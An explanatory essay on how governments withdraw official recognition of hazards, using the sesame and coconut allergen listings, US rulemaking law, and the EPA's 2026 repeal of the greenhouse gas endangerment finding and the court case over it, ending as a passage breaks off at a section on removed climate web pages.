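# How officially recognized hazards lose their status, and what could protect AI risk categories from the same reversal

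## What it means for a government to recognize a hazard

Governments recognize hazards by naming them in laws, regulations, official findings, lists and web pages. As a result, companies must test or label their products, agencies gather statistics, and doctors, courts and other governments rely on the official record. A later government can remove a hazard from the record even though the hazard still exists, as has happened in the United States since 2025 in climate policy, air pollution and vaccination. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because laws, voluntary frameworks and developers' policies now name kinds of harm from AI that someone must assess or manage. Most of these AI risk categories are only a few years old.

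In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency wrote that its Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis but "is not basing this action on a new finding". It relied mainly on its interpretation that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in response to global climate change. Guillén and Chemnick's *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (2026) reports that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which independently advise the federal government, had concluded that the evidence of harm was stronger than in 2009.

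### Hazard, risk and recognition

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, defines it similarly, as "a potential source of harm", and applies the term to substances, processes, premises and activities as well as products. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard under given conditions. The International Labour Organization's *Clarification on terminology and implications of using "biological hazards" vs. "biological risks"* makes the same distinction. Sesame is a hazard to someone with a sesame allergy even if there is none in the house. Their risk depends on how often they unknowingly eat it and how badly they react.

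Official recognition is a statement by a public body that a hazard exists and falls within its concern, whether or not legal duties follow. In 2026, EPA ended its recognition of greenhouse gases as a hazard by denying that the danger fell within its concern under the relevant provision, while declining to settle whether the gases are dangerous. The document that contains a recognition is called its instrument, and the type of instrument largely determines how easily a later government can withdraw the recognition.

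Sesame also shows how recognition creates legal duties. US law listed eight major food allergens until Congress added sesame in the *FASTER Act of 2021* by changing a few words in a definition. As a result, manufacturers have had to label sesame as an allergen on packaged foods and dietary supplements since January 1, 2023, according to *The FASTER Act*, a consumer page from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

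The Act also gave the health secretary 18 months to report on how federal agencies track the prevalence and severity of food allergies, where the gaps are and how to close them, including by supporting research into better tests. The Act appropriated no money, but people seeking funding for allergy research can now cite it.

Other governments can build on a listing too. In *CA SB68*, the California Legislature added sesame to the state's own list of major allergens. The state's disclosure requirement covers the same nine foods as the federal list, according to Snow's *California's New Allergen-Disclosure Law* (2025), and applies to restaurant chains with 20 or more locations. Since July 1, 2026, those chains have had to tell customers in writing about allergens in their dishes, according to Pradhan's *California's Restaurant Allergen Disclosure Requirements Are Now in Effect* (2026). If Congress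 removed sesame from the federal definition, California's list would still include it.

Congress named sesame as a hazard in the law itself. In other areas it lets an agency identify the hazard and sets in advance the duty that follows. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA Administrator "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or ..." (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* divides this judgment into two findings: that the pollution endangers people, and that the emissions in question cause or contribute to it. Once EPA has made both, it must regulate. Because regulation depends on these findings, vehicle and engine manufacturers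 no longer had to measure, report or control greenhouse gas emissions after EPA withdrew its finding on those gases, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The instruments, from web page to treaty

The table ranks the main instruments by how many people must agree to create one. The details are for the US federal government.

| Instrument | Who creates it | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
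|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Agency staff | The same agency | An internal decision, usually with no comment period |
| Guidance or voluntary framework | An agency | The same agency | A new edition or a withdrawal; general law demands no comment period |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president | A signature |
| Agency finding with legal force | An agency, where a statute asks for its judgment | The same agency, or a court | Usually a public comment period, and reasons that survive in court |
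| Regulation | An agency, using power from Congress | The same agency, a court, or Congress | A public comment period and reasons that survive in court, or an act of Congress |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Congress and the president; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional | A new act, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto |
| Treaty | The president, two-thirds of the Senate, and other countries | In practice, the president | Notice to the other parties on the treaty's terms |

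A treaty takes the most agreement to create, but a statute is a bigger obstacle to a president who wants to stop recognizing a hazard. The Constitution has no provision on withdrawing from treaties, and presidents have left them without asking Congress. A treaty does still bind the other parties after one country leaves.

The allergen list shows the difference between guidance and statute. The statute names "tree nuts" as a group, and for years FDA guidance specified which nuts belong to it. Coconut was among them for more than a decade, and omitting it from labels led to warning letters and product recalls, according to FDA Law Blog's *To Be or Coco-Not To Be* (2025). In January 2025, FDA removed coconut by issuing a new edition of the guidance. The agency could not have done the same to sesame. "FDA cannot change the list of major food allergens", it wrote in a reply published in Penn State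 Food Safety's *Coconut No Longer Considered an Allergen Requiring Labeling* (2025), because federal law defines the term. FDA can still require labels for further allergens by regulation, so the statute sets a minimum.

Voluntary frameworks, including the main US government framework for managing AI risk, belong on the same row as FDA's guidance.

Executive orders are instructions from the president to the agencies. A president can issue or revoke one quickly, but an order cannot cancel a regulation or a finding that has the force of law. On the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order directing EPA to review the endangerment finding. The finding stayed in force for more than another year because EPA had to propose the repeal, take comments and issue a final rule, which took effect on April 20, 2026.

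### How US agencies make and unmake rules

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the general law on how federal agencies issue regulations. Under its notice-and-comment process, an agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the substance of the rule and the legal authority it claims. Anyone may comment. The agency then publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the significant comments, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Is the Agency Following the APA?*, courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that an agency cannot adopt something nobody had a chance to discuss.

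Repealing a rule takes the same steps as adopting one. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, a guide for members of Congress, explain that an agency must issue a new rule to repeal an old one, and that courts generally apply the same requirement to delaying a published rule's effective date. But a new administration can withdraw a final rule before it appears in the Federal Register without consulting anyone. Interpretive rules and policy statements, which include most guidance, need no comment period. An agency may also skip the comment period for "good cause", when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

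Congress has shorter ways to undo a regulation. It can repeal the regulation itself or, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, amend the statute that gives the agency its power. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel a recent rule through a fast-track resolution that the president signs, and the agency may not then reissue a substantially similar rule. Bowers and Sheffner point out that Congress can also protect a regulation by forbidding the agency by statute to amend or repeal it, or by denying the agency the funds to do so.

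Courts can then review the agency's decision. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges decide whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation, but they may not substitute their own policy. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it. The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned the removal of a protection. The highway safety agency had rescinded a rule requiring automatic restraints in cars, and the Supreme Court set the rescission aside because the agency had not addressed the benefits of airbags or its own earlier finding that automatic restraints saved lives.

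Courts review a repeal no more strictly than a new rule. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must have good reasons for its new policy and believe it is better than the old one, but need not prove that it is better. The Court required a more detailed justification, however, when people have come to rely heavily on the old policy or when the new one rests on facts that contradict the agency's earlier findings. These requirements can apply even to a policy that needs no comment period. The Department of Homeland Security used a memorandum to create its program for immigrants who arrived as children, and another to end it. The Supreme Court ruled against the second memorandum in 2020, in part because the department had not considered how much people had come to depend on the program.

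The *Fox* rule partly explains why EPA's 2026 endangerment repeal relied on legal arguments rather than scientific ones. An agency that claims the facts have changed must address its earlier factual findings, but it has much less to address on that score if it claims the law never allowed the policy. EPA's July 2025 draft relied on a review of climate science by five contrarian scientists picked by the Energy Secretary. After heavy criticism in the comments, the agency dropped the scientific argument and kept the legal ones. Environmental and public health groups still sued over the procedure it followed, as Chemnick reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026).

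Courts, though, now defer less to agencies' legal arguments. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was a permissible one. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it consistently since. They also still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The ruling did not overturn earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

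A new administration can no longer drop a recognized hazard by reading the statute narrowly and expect judges to accept that reading just because it is plausible. But if judges agree with the narrow reading, a later administration can restore a broader one only if the courts change their minds or Congress passes a new law. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could sometimes return to a broader reading of an ambiguous statute, even against an earlier court ruling.

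### Telling a reversal from a correction

Durability is how likely recognition is to survive a change of government or priorities when the evidence has not changed. The condition at the end is essential. Some hazards are on official lists by mistake, or on evidence that later work overturns, as happened with the sweetener saccharin, and a list that nobody can correct is a bad list. So one needs a way to separate two kinds of removal. A reversal is a loss of recognition that new evidence about the hazard does not explain. An evidence-based delisting is the removal of a hazard because better evidence shows that it is absent or negligible. Three questions help to tell them apart:

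1. Did the evidence about the hazard change?
2. Did the government give a reason?
3. Would the same kind of reason have been enough to add the hazard?

The last question is meant to prevent a double standard between listing and removal. If an agency lists allergens based on how many people react and how severely, it should use the same criteria to decide whether to remove them.

FDA's delisting of coconut mostly passes this test. FDA gave a reason, which Covington's *FDA Finalizes Two Guidance Documents Related to Food Allergens* (2025) summarizes as the lack of a "robust body of evidence" for treating coconut and several other nuts as major allergens. The same criteria could also support adding allergens, since they come from a companion guidance that, as Daily Intake reported in *FDA Issues Two Final Guidance Documents on Allergens* (2025), identifies the scientific factors for judging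 allergens not yet on the statutory list. The revision that delisted coconut also widened "milk" to include goats' and sheep's milk, and "eggs" to include duck and quail eggs, so FDA was not only removing labeling requirements. Whether the evidence changed is less clear. FDA carried out a new scientific review, which found a weak case for listing coconut but did not establish that it is harmless, and some people do react to it. FDA based the delisting on evidence, though there is room to argue about what risk counts as "negligible."

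EPA's withdrawal of the endangerment finding, by contrast, was a reversal. EPA explained its reasons at length, but they concerned its authority under the Clean Air Act. It disclaimed any new finding on the science, and the National Academies had found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger. Authority alone would not have been enough to list greenhouse gases in 2009, because EPA also had to show that they were dangerous. The withdrawal may still be lawful. If EPA's reading of the Act is right, the agency had to stop regulating, and Congress would have to provide any remedy.

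The test's first question is a weak point, because a government that wants to stop recognizing a hazard can commission a report to support the claim that the evidence has changed. Someone other than the officials who want to withdraw recognition has to answer that question.

A hazard can lose its status when an agency or legislature repeals the legal instrument that recognizes it. A government can also leave the law in place but take down the pages and datasets through which people learn of the hazard. It can keep the hazard listed but stop counting the harm, so that deaths and illnesses no longer affect its decisions. Or it can replace the experts whose judgment a listing depends on and act on their successors' advice. Notice-and-comment requirements clearly apply to the repeal of a regulation, but only in some cases to the other methods.

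## Repeal by reinterpreting the law: the greenhouse gas endangerment finding

The endangerment finding depended on one sentence of the Clean Air Act, and EPA withdrew it by reading that sentence differently. The agency had changed its reading of the Act before. In 1998 its general counsel wrote that carbon dioxide was an air pollutant within EPA's authority. In 2003 the same office concluded in a new memorandum that the Act gave EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases for their effect on the climate. EPA returned to the broad view in 2009 and the narrow view in 2026, although Congress had not amended the key words since 1977.

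### From a petition to a finding

Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that cause or contribute to dangerous air pollution. Congress wrote the first version in 1965, when the main worry was smog, and it covered pollution that "endangers" health or welfare. Congress later widened it to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" them, so that EPA would not have to wait until harm was certain. The Act defines "air pollutant" broadly, and its list of effects on welfare includes effects on weather and climate.

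In October 1999, 19 environmental organizations petitioned EPA to use this section against greenhouse gases. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the gases were not air pollutants under the Act and that, even if they were, regulating them one sector at a time would be inefficient and would undercut President Bush's preference for voluntary measures and international negotiation. Massachusetts, 11 other states and some of the petitioners sued.

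The Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that the Act's definition of air pollutant covers "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe", and that EPA has "statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases from new motor vehicles". The Court required EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, or explain why the science was too uncertain to tell, and to base its reasons on the statute. It did not order EPA to find them dangerous.

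The Bush administration responded in 2008 with a request for comments, in which EPA's Administrator warned of "an unprecedented expansion of EPA authority". The Obama administration made the finding in December 2009. First, EPA found that six greenhouse gases together endanger public health and welfare through effects including heat waves, ozone pollution, extreme weather, rising seas and strained water supplies. It relied mainly on assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the National Research Council. Second, it found that American motor vehicles contribute to the problem. In 2005 they produced 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and about 23 percent of the country's. Their emissions exceeded those of every country except China, Russia, India and the United States itself, according to the Congressional Research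 Service.

### Sixteen years in force

EPA set the first greenhouse gas limits for cars and light trucks in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011. It issued further rules in 2012, 2016, 2020, 2021 and 2024. Meanwhile, opponents challenged the finding itself. Members of Congress introduced resolutions against it soon after it appeared, but neither chamber passed one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court never reviewed it. EPA rejected petitions to reconsider it in 2010 and 2022.

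The finding also survived President Trump's first term. In 2020 EPA loosened the limits for cars and light trucks, but it still set limits, which required the finding. The finding probably survived partly because the legal case for repeal was weaker then. The Supreme Court had not yet decided *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) or *Loper Bright* (2024), both of which EPA relied on heavily in 2026. Without those rulings, an attempt at repeal would probably have had to rest more on the science.

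EPA published its proposal to withdraw the finding on August 1, 2025. It offered legal arguments and, as an alternative, a new scientific judgment that the 2009 conclusions lacked support. EPA received about 572,000 written comments, the largest share of them on the scientific alternative. In the final rule, EPA said it had set this alternative aside because an agency with no authority over the subject could not settle disputes about the science. EPA usually publishes a technical support document with an endangerment finding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it published none for the repeal.

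### What counts as air pollution

EPA's central argument is that "air pollution" now means pollution that harms people or their surroundings through local or regional exposure. Greenhouse gases spread evenly around the globe and cause harm by warming it, so under this reading section 202(a)(1) does not cover them, however much harm they cause.

Respectable arguments support this reinterpretation. The pollutants that Congress names in section 202, such as carbon monoxide, particulates and benzene, harm people exposed to them or to what they turn into, such as smog. EPA conceded in 2009 that none of the health effects it had identified came from direct exposure to greenhouse gases. When Congress wanted EPA to address a global atmospheric problem, the thinning of the ozone layer, it added a separate title to the Act in 1990. EPA also argues that the 2009 reading sets no limit on which emissions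 the section could cover. Water vapor is a greenhouse gas too, and cars emit it. EPA left it out in 2009 because scientists did not understand the effect of those emissions well enough, a reason based on policy and evidence rather than on the statute.

Opponents of the repeal rely mainly on *Massachusetts*, in which they say the Supreme Court already decided that EPA may regulate these gases from new vehicles. EPA replies that the Court interpreted only the term "air pollutant" and left the meaning of "air pollution" open. The agency cites *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the Court said that "air pollutant" can have a narrower meaning in particular parts of the Act. But that case concerned permits for factories and power plants, whereas *Massachusetts* concerned section 202(a)(1) itself.

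*Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies, but this helps EPA less than it might seem to, because the Court in *Massachusetts* did not defer to the agency. It rejected the agency's reading as contrary to the text. The definition of welfare is also a problem for EPA, because it mentions climate. EPA responds that dictionaries of the period defined climate as the prevailing weather of a particular region. But a warmer planet changes the prevailing weather of particular regions, and much of the 2009 finding was about such changes.

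Precedent therefore favors the challengers on this point. But the Supreme Court can narrow its own precedents, and none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court.

### Whether a finding can stand alone

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases were dangerous, and it set the first emission standards for them some months later. EPA now says the Clean Air Act forbids issuing the finding separately from the standards. Section 202(a)(1) directs the Administrator to set standards for emissions that he judges dangerous, and it does not mention issuing that judgment by itself. By EPA's count, the agency used the provision in at least fifteen final rules between 1965 and 2009, each time making its findings and setting its standards together.

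Because of this separation, the 2009 finding by itself required nothing of anyone, so EPA declined to consider costs when making it. EPA saw no need to reopen the question of danger in the later vehicle rules, because it had already answered that question in the finding. EPA contends that it therefore never weighed the danger against the cost and effectiveness of regulation. It cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required the agency to give at least some attention to cost.

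The 2009 finding is vulnerable because EPA justified issuing it separately from emission standards by noting that the Act was silent on timing. Since *Loper Bright*, an agency cannot treat silence as permission. But the challengers have better arguments than silence. The Supreme Court had sent the question of danger back to EPA as a separate question, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2012 that the policy consequences of regulating were irrelevant to it. Some commenters added that EPA had reaffirmed the finding, with newer evidence, in the same rules that set the later standards, which would have repaired the defect. EPA answered that those rules relied on the same misreading of the Act, which is persuasive only if EPA is right about the misreading.

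### Danger and contribution as one question

EPA also objects to the 2009 finding's two-part structure. The first part addressed whether the world's greenhouse gases are dangerous, and the second whether American vehicles add to them. EPA now says the Act requires it to answer a single question, whether emissions from new American vehicles contribute enough to the danger.

Some of its criticisms are technical and fair. The danger comes from gases built up over many years from all sources, but EPA measured vehicles' contribution as a share of one year's emissions. It counted six gases when assessing the danger, though vehicles emit only four of them. It also used emissions from every vehicle on the road, while section 202(a)(1) covers only new ones. EPA adds that "cause" and "contribute" include the ordinary legal requirement of proximate cause, which means a harm can be too remote from an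 act to count as its result.

This argument fits poorly with the word "contribute", which ordinarily covers a partial cause. Congress required a *significant* contribution in the Act's provision on power plants and other stationary sources, but left that qualifier out of the vehicle provision. EPA reasoned in 2009 that climate change has so many sources that each could be dismissed as too small to matter, leaving nobody responsible for any of it. A majority of the D.C. Circuit panel in *American Lung Association v. EPA* (2021) made a similar point about power plants, writing that if they did not contribute significantly, it would be "nigh impossible for any source of greenhouse gas pollution" to do so. The Supreme Court reversed the decision the next year on a different ground, that EPA had exceeded its powers in the way it tried to regulate the plants.

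### Whether Congress had to speak clearly

EPA bases its next argument on that reversal, *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia*, the Court applied the doctrine to a rule that would have moved electricity generation away from fossil fuels. EPA says that how the nation responds to climate change is a question of similar importance, and that a general power to set vehicle emission standards does not clearly include it. It points out that its own 2024 standards pushed manufacturers toward electric vehicles.

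*Massachusetts* is an obstacle here too. The doctrine comes partly from *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Court refused to let FDA regulate tobacco without a clearer instruction from Congress. EPA relied on that case when it denied the greenhouse gas petition in 2003, but the Court rejected that argument in *Massachusetts* because it found nothing in the Clean Air Act to suggest that Congress had meant to exclude greenhouse gases.

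The finding itself required no particular technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers met the standards that followed it through a mix of better combustion engines, electrification and flexible compliance rules. The major-questions argument is strongest against the 2024 standards, so some commenters suggested that EPA repeal only those and leave the finding alone.

### The futility argument

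Finally, EPA argues that regulating American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate. It modeled what would happen if every vehicle in the country, new and old, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the results to approximate the effect of the 2024 standards.

| Effect avoided, as printed in the rule | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, if all US vehicles stopped emitting | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C |
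| Sea level rise, if all US vehicles stopped emitting | 0.09 cm | 1.40 cm |
| Warming, at half that effect | 0.007 °C | 0.019 °C |
| Sea level rise, at half that effect | 0.005 cm | 0.7 cm |

One entry looks like a misprint, since half of 0.09 cm is 0.045 cm. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a blog post in favor of the repeal, combines figures for different years. It pairs 0.007 °C, the temperature figure for 2050, with 0.7 cm, which is for 2100. The temperature figure for 2100 is 0.019 °C.

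EPA calls all of these effects trivial. It notes that measurements of global temperature varied by 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the warming that would be avoided by 2100 if every American vehicle stopped emitting. Courts generally assume that Congress does not want agencies to impose heavy burdens for negligible gains, so a costly regulation that achieves almost nothing is hard to defend under any statute. EPA treats about one percent of a problem as a negligible share.

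Unlike the other arguments, the futility argument assumes that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because EPA accepted the climate models for the purpose of the calculation. With this argument, EPA disputes only the remedy. Its comparison with the variability of measurements shows that the effect would be hard to detect, but not that it would be harmless, because a small addition to the average temperature affects everyone and lasts a long time. The effect on emissions is also large: EPA itself estimates that the repeal will add 8,300 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2027 and 2055, about four and a half times what the whole US transportation sector emitted in 2022.

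The objection about small shares also applies here. One could make a calculation like EPA's for any single sector of any single country. In *Massachusetts*, when deciding whether the state could sue, the Court described the contribution of American vehicles as meaningful even though regulating them would not by itself stop global warming.

The challengers also object to the procedure. EPA asked for comments on futility in 2025 but ran its updated modeling only afterward, so the public first saw the results in the final rule. A petition for reconsideration published by the environmental law group Earthjustice calls the analysis entirely new and fatally flawed. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must reopen a rule if an objection is central to the outcome and the objector could not practicably have raised it during the comment period.

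### Would one argument be enough?

EPA counts five separate grounds for the repeal: the three readings of section 202(a)(1), the major questions doctrine, and futility. It wrote that each is severable, meaning that the repeal should stand if even one survives in court. A court can uphold an agency's decision on one valid ground if it is clear that the agency would have made the same decision on that ground alone, and EPA says it would have.

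The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program objects that EPA interweaves its justifications, blurring separate steps of analysis. Parts of the rule support this objection. For example, EPA uses futility both as evidence for its reading of "air pollution" and as an independent ground. EPA also says at one point that any of the grounds would justify withdrawing both the finding and the standards, but elsewhere it says only that futility would justify repealing the standards even if the finding were sound.

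How durable the repeal is depends heavily on which argument the courts accept. If they accept EPA's reading of "air pollution", or hold that Congress had to speak more clearly, a later EPA could not restore the finding under section 202(a)(1) on its own. If they accept only the argument about timing, it could issue a new finding and new standards in a single rule. If they rule only that EPA must judge danger and contribution together, it could also issue a new finding, but would need to show more about each class of new vehicles. If they accept only the argument that standards would be futile, the finding might remain in place with no standards under it. That would be odd, because under the Act EPA "shall" set standards for vehicle pollution it has judged dangerous.

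### The savings and the costs

In its fact sheet on the rule, EPA says the repeal will save Americans over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. This is a gross figure that leaves out the extra fuel costs for people who buy less efficient vehicles, as well as changes in repairs, insurance and congestion. EPA includes these in its full analysis, where the four scenarios range from a net benefit of $920 billion to a net cost of $180 billion. If the $1.3 trillion applies to the least favorable scenario, the costs in that scenario total nearly $1.5 trillion.

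The four scenarios differ mainly in how they treat fuel. The first uses the government's standard forecast of energy prices, and the second assumes that oil falls to $47 a barrel. The other two repeat these cases but count fuel costs for only two and a half years. Both changes make the repeal look better, so the first scenario is presumably the one that shows a loss.

None of the four includes a dollar value for climate damage, or for illness and death from the other pollutants that vehicles emit. EPA included both in 2024, when it estimated net benefits of about $2 trillion from the standards for cars and other light and medium vehicles and $280 billion from the standards for heavy trucks. The Congressional Research Service warns that the two sets of estimates are hard to compare, partly because of this difference and partly because Congress ended tax credits for electric vehicles between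 the two.

EPA says it did not rely on the cost analysis for any part of the repeal. Yet its futility argument depends on the claim that the standards impose trillions of dollars in costs for almost no benefit. If the full accounts show that drivers would lose more than they gain from the repeal under standard fuel prices, the claim about costs becomes harder to defend.

### The case in the D.C. Circuit

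Seventeen public health and environmental organizations challenged the rule on February 18, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. The case is *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, No. 26-1037. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes two waves of litigation. A group of young people, the electric vehicle industry, a service workers' union and federally recognized Tribes also filed petitions. Massachusetts filed again, this time with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side.

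*American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), a record of court filings in Columbia Law School's Climate Litigation Database, covers the main events since then. In April, several of the challengers asked the court to delay scheduling the main written arguments until EPA answered their petition to take comments on the futility modeling.

On April 22 the court set deadlines of May 20 for procedural motions and June 4 for motions that could dispose of the case. It said it would ask for proposals on the main briefing only after ruling on those motions, according to the text quoted in Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal.

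Challengers filed two motions on May 20. Some asked the court to make EPA complete its official record of the rulemaking, saying the agency had left out two of their comments and the version of its responses to comments that existed when it announced the rule. The young people asked for a stay, which would have suspended the repeal during the case. They argued that the extra emissions would threaten their lives and violate their rights under the Fifth Amendment and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The other challengers took no position on the stay, according to the Climate Litigation Database, and EPA and the carmakers' main trade association opposed it.

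On July 29, a group of challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could act on the reconsideration petitions. EPA and the states supporting it objected.

On October 5 the court refused the stay, because the young people had not met the "stringent" requirements for one, and also refused the pause. It left the dispute over the record to the judges who will decide the case, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for the main briefs. As of November 25, the database listed nothing after that order. So in December 2026 the repeal is in force, and the court has not yet ruled on any of EPA's five grounds.

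### Why both sides watch the calendar

Supporters of the repeal want the Supreme Court to decide the case before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. The law firm Davis Polk expects the litigation to reach the Supreme Court. Menton accuses the D.C. Circuit of moving slowly enough to give a new Democratic administration the chance to reverse course. It could stop defending the rule and begin work on a new finding. The court's October order turned down the challengers' request for more delay, which somewhat weakens the accusation, but the case did spend its first eight months on preliminary matters.

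Delay hurts the challengers because the Act's standards apply only to new vehicles. Every model year sold without limits adds cars and trucks that will stay on the road for years, and a later rule cannot apply to them. A new administration would also need time to reverse the repeal. The present one took almost 13 months to get from the president's first order to a signed repeal, and a replacement would have to include new standards if the courts accept EPA's argument about timing.

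They may still prefer a slow case to a quick defeat. A Supreme Court ruling that "air pollution" excludes climate change would bind every later administration, and it could also undermine other greenhouse gas rules. EPA made a separate greenhouse gas finding for aircraft in 2016, and it regulates power plants and oil and gas facilities under other sections of the Act. Those rules don't legally depend on the 2009 finding, but they all cite it as scientific support, and several parts of the Act use similar language about endangerment. Davis Polk describes the repeal as ultimately aimed at greenhouse gas regulation under the whole Act.

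A ruling for the challengers could be just as lasting. If the Supreme Court held that section 202(a)(1) covers climate change, an administration that wanted to drop the finding would have to argue that the gases are not dangerous and defend that claim against the scientific record.

### A broad law works in both directions

Congress wrote section 202(a)(1) in general terms, so EPA did not need a new law in 2009 to recognize a hazard that few legislators had in mind in 1965. In 2026 the same general terms let EPA argue that the section had never covered that hazard.

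Members of Congress have tried to settle the matter by amending the Act's definition of air pollutant. Bills introduced in 2011 and 2017 would have removed greenhouse gases from the definition, and a bill in the 2023–2024 session would have added them, but none became law. Pielke, in *Making Sense of the EPA Endangerment Finding Rule*, calls some of the Act's ambiguities "political Rorschach tests" and observes that under *Loper Bright*, Congress is expected to be both precise and current. That is a demanding standard for Congress, which last changed these words almost fifty years ago.

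EPA wrote that climate policy had been a major issue in the 2024 election and that the change of administration was "an independent and sufficient basis for reassessing and revising legal interpretations". An election is a legitimate reason to revisit policy, but it provides no evidence about a hazard. When a hazard's recognition depends on an agency's interpretation of the law, each election could lead to its reversal until a court settles what the law means.

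When an agency repeals a policy because it lacks authority, it can also avoid the usual duty to weigh how much people have relied on that policy. Commenters told EPA that manufacturers and their suppliers had invested $211 billion since 2007 in complying with the standards. EPA said it had considered the point, but that no amount of reliance could give it a power Congress had withheld. It refused to phase the standards out gradually for the same reason.

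Some statutes make it harder for an agency to reverse a decision. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to propose a standard within 24 months of deciding to regulate a contaminant. When EPA tried to withdraw one such decision, the D.C. Circuit held in *NRDC v. Regan* (2023) that the Act did not allow it. Opponents of repealing the endangerment finding cited that case. EPA replied that section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act contains no comparable sequence or deadline, and that it does not limit reconsideration of a finding beyond its reference to the Administrator's "judgment."

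## Removal of hazard information from government websites

In early December 2025, EPA edited its web page on the causes of climate change. It deleted everything about human causes and kept the account of natural climate variations. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a North American network of academics and volunteers, monitors federal environmental websites and recorded the edit. EDGI's *EPA Scrubs Information About Climate Change Indicators and Impacts* reports that EPA also removed at least 80 pages about climate change around the same time.

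EPA made these changes without publishing a proposal or taking public comment, though it had to do both before withdrawing the endangerment finding two months later.

### Few rules cover web pages

Agencies communicate with the public mainly through their websites. Yet very few policies govern how they write, change or remove web content, according to *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025), EDGI's report on the first six months of President Trump's second term. The Information Quality Act requires agencies to publish accurate information, but a federal appeals court held in 2006 that it gives outsiders no rights they can enforce in court. The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act calls for sites that are user-centric, accessible and cost-efficient, according to the Department of Energy's *Website Strategy Guidelines*. A site that omits a hazard could meet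 all three requirements. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records, but it doesn't require them to keep those records publicly posted.

The main exception is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to give notice of significant changes. Plaintiffs have used this requirement to get pages restored.

The damage from a removal depends on where else the government has recorded the hazard. On September 9, 2026, EPA took down five pages about its 2016 study of hydraulic fracturing ("fracking") and drinking water, according to EDGI's *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026). The study had concluded that fracking can affect drinking water in some circumstances. Taking down the pages did not retract that conclusion, but someone with a well near a drilling site will have more trouble finding it. Removing an explanatory page, such as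 the one on the causes of climate change, can do more damage because it may be the only place where an agency tells the public about a hazard in plain language.

Governments also have good reasons to change their websites. EPA deleted its references to an advisory council on historically Black colleges after an executive order ended the council, and leaving them up would have misled people. A new administration is entitled to explain its own policies instead of its predecessor's. But an agency can use the same informal process to delete facts about a hazard.

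A later administration can restore a page as easily as an earlier one removed it. In April 2017, EPA took down a site that helped state, local and tribal governments deal with climate change. Miller (2017) reported in *As climate change fades from government sites, a struggle to archive data* that the site returned three months later without the word "climate" in its title. The Biden administration rebuilt EPA's main climate site, and the second Trump administration left it nearly untouched for six months before starting to dismantle it.

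### What EDGI counts

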